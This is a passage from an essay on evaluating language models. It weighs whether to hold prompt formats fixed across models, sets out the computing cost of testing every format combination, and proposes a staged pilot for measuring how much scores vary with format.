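The International Network's guidance, which builds on the January draft, has the most useful advice on whether to keep prompts the same across models. It recommends always keeping the scoring the same but choosing prompts to fit the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's ability should adapt the prompt to the model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model can do. The guidance also recommends several trials per question and suggests worst-case statistics for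 assessing risk.

But the guidance doesn't specify how many prompt formats to test. It also excludes agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover experiments like Kim's. *EvalSafetyGap* fills part of the gap by listing the minimum details to publish: the exact template, the settings for generating replies, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants, and the rule for combining their scores.

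### The case against testing everything

Testing every combination would take a great deal of computation. Four example counts, four kinds of example, two ways of delivering the examples, two templates and three wordings make 192 prompts. With 198 questions and ten replies to each, the model would write 380,160 replies. At 10,000 tokens per reply, that is 3.8 billion tokens, compared with 158 million for the eight prompts in the table. Sclar and colleagues could search 320 formats with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average, but their classification tasks needed only short answers.

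Many of the combinations would also be unrealistic. Few people put thousands of words of irrelevant prose before a physics question, so testing with filler helps explain why performance drops but provides little evidence about everyday reliability. Sclar and colleagues limited their search to formats that a well-meaning user might plausibly choose. An evaluator could do the same when measuring format spread and report the results with filler separately.

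A developer could also argue that its recommended format is the only fair standard. DeepSeek told users not to give R1 examples, so a low few-shot score partly measures the effect of ignoring that advice. This is a good reason to include each model's recommended format in any comparison, because developers disagree about examples and a single common format would favour some models.

The argument is a weaker reason to test only the recommended format. Many users never read the documentation, and a developer can recommend whichever format makes its model look best. For tests of dangerous abilities, the recommended format is only a starting point, because attackers will use any format that works.

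A reasonable compromise is to test in stages. The evaluator could begin with four prompts (the recommended format, a paraphrase, similar traces and long filler) and 50 questions that the model gets right 20% to 80% of the time. Accuracy has less room to change on questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Running all eight prompts on new questions would be worthwhile only if the pilot showed a large difference or an important decision depended on the score. With ten replies to each question under each prompt, the pilot takes 2,000 replies, about an eighth of the full test.
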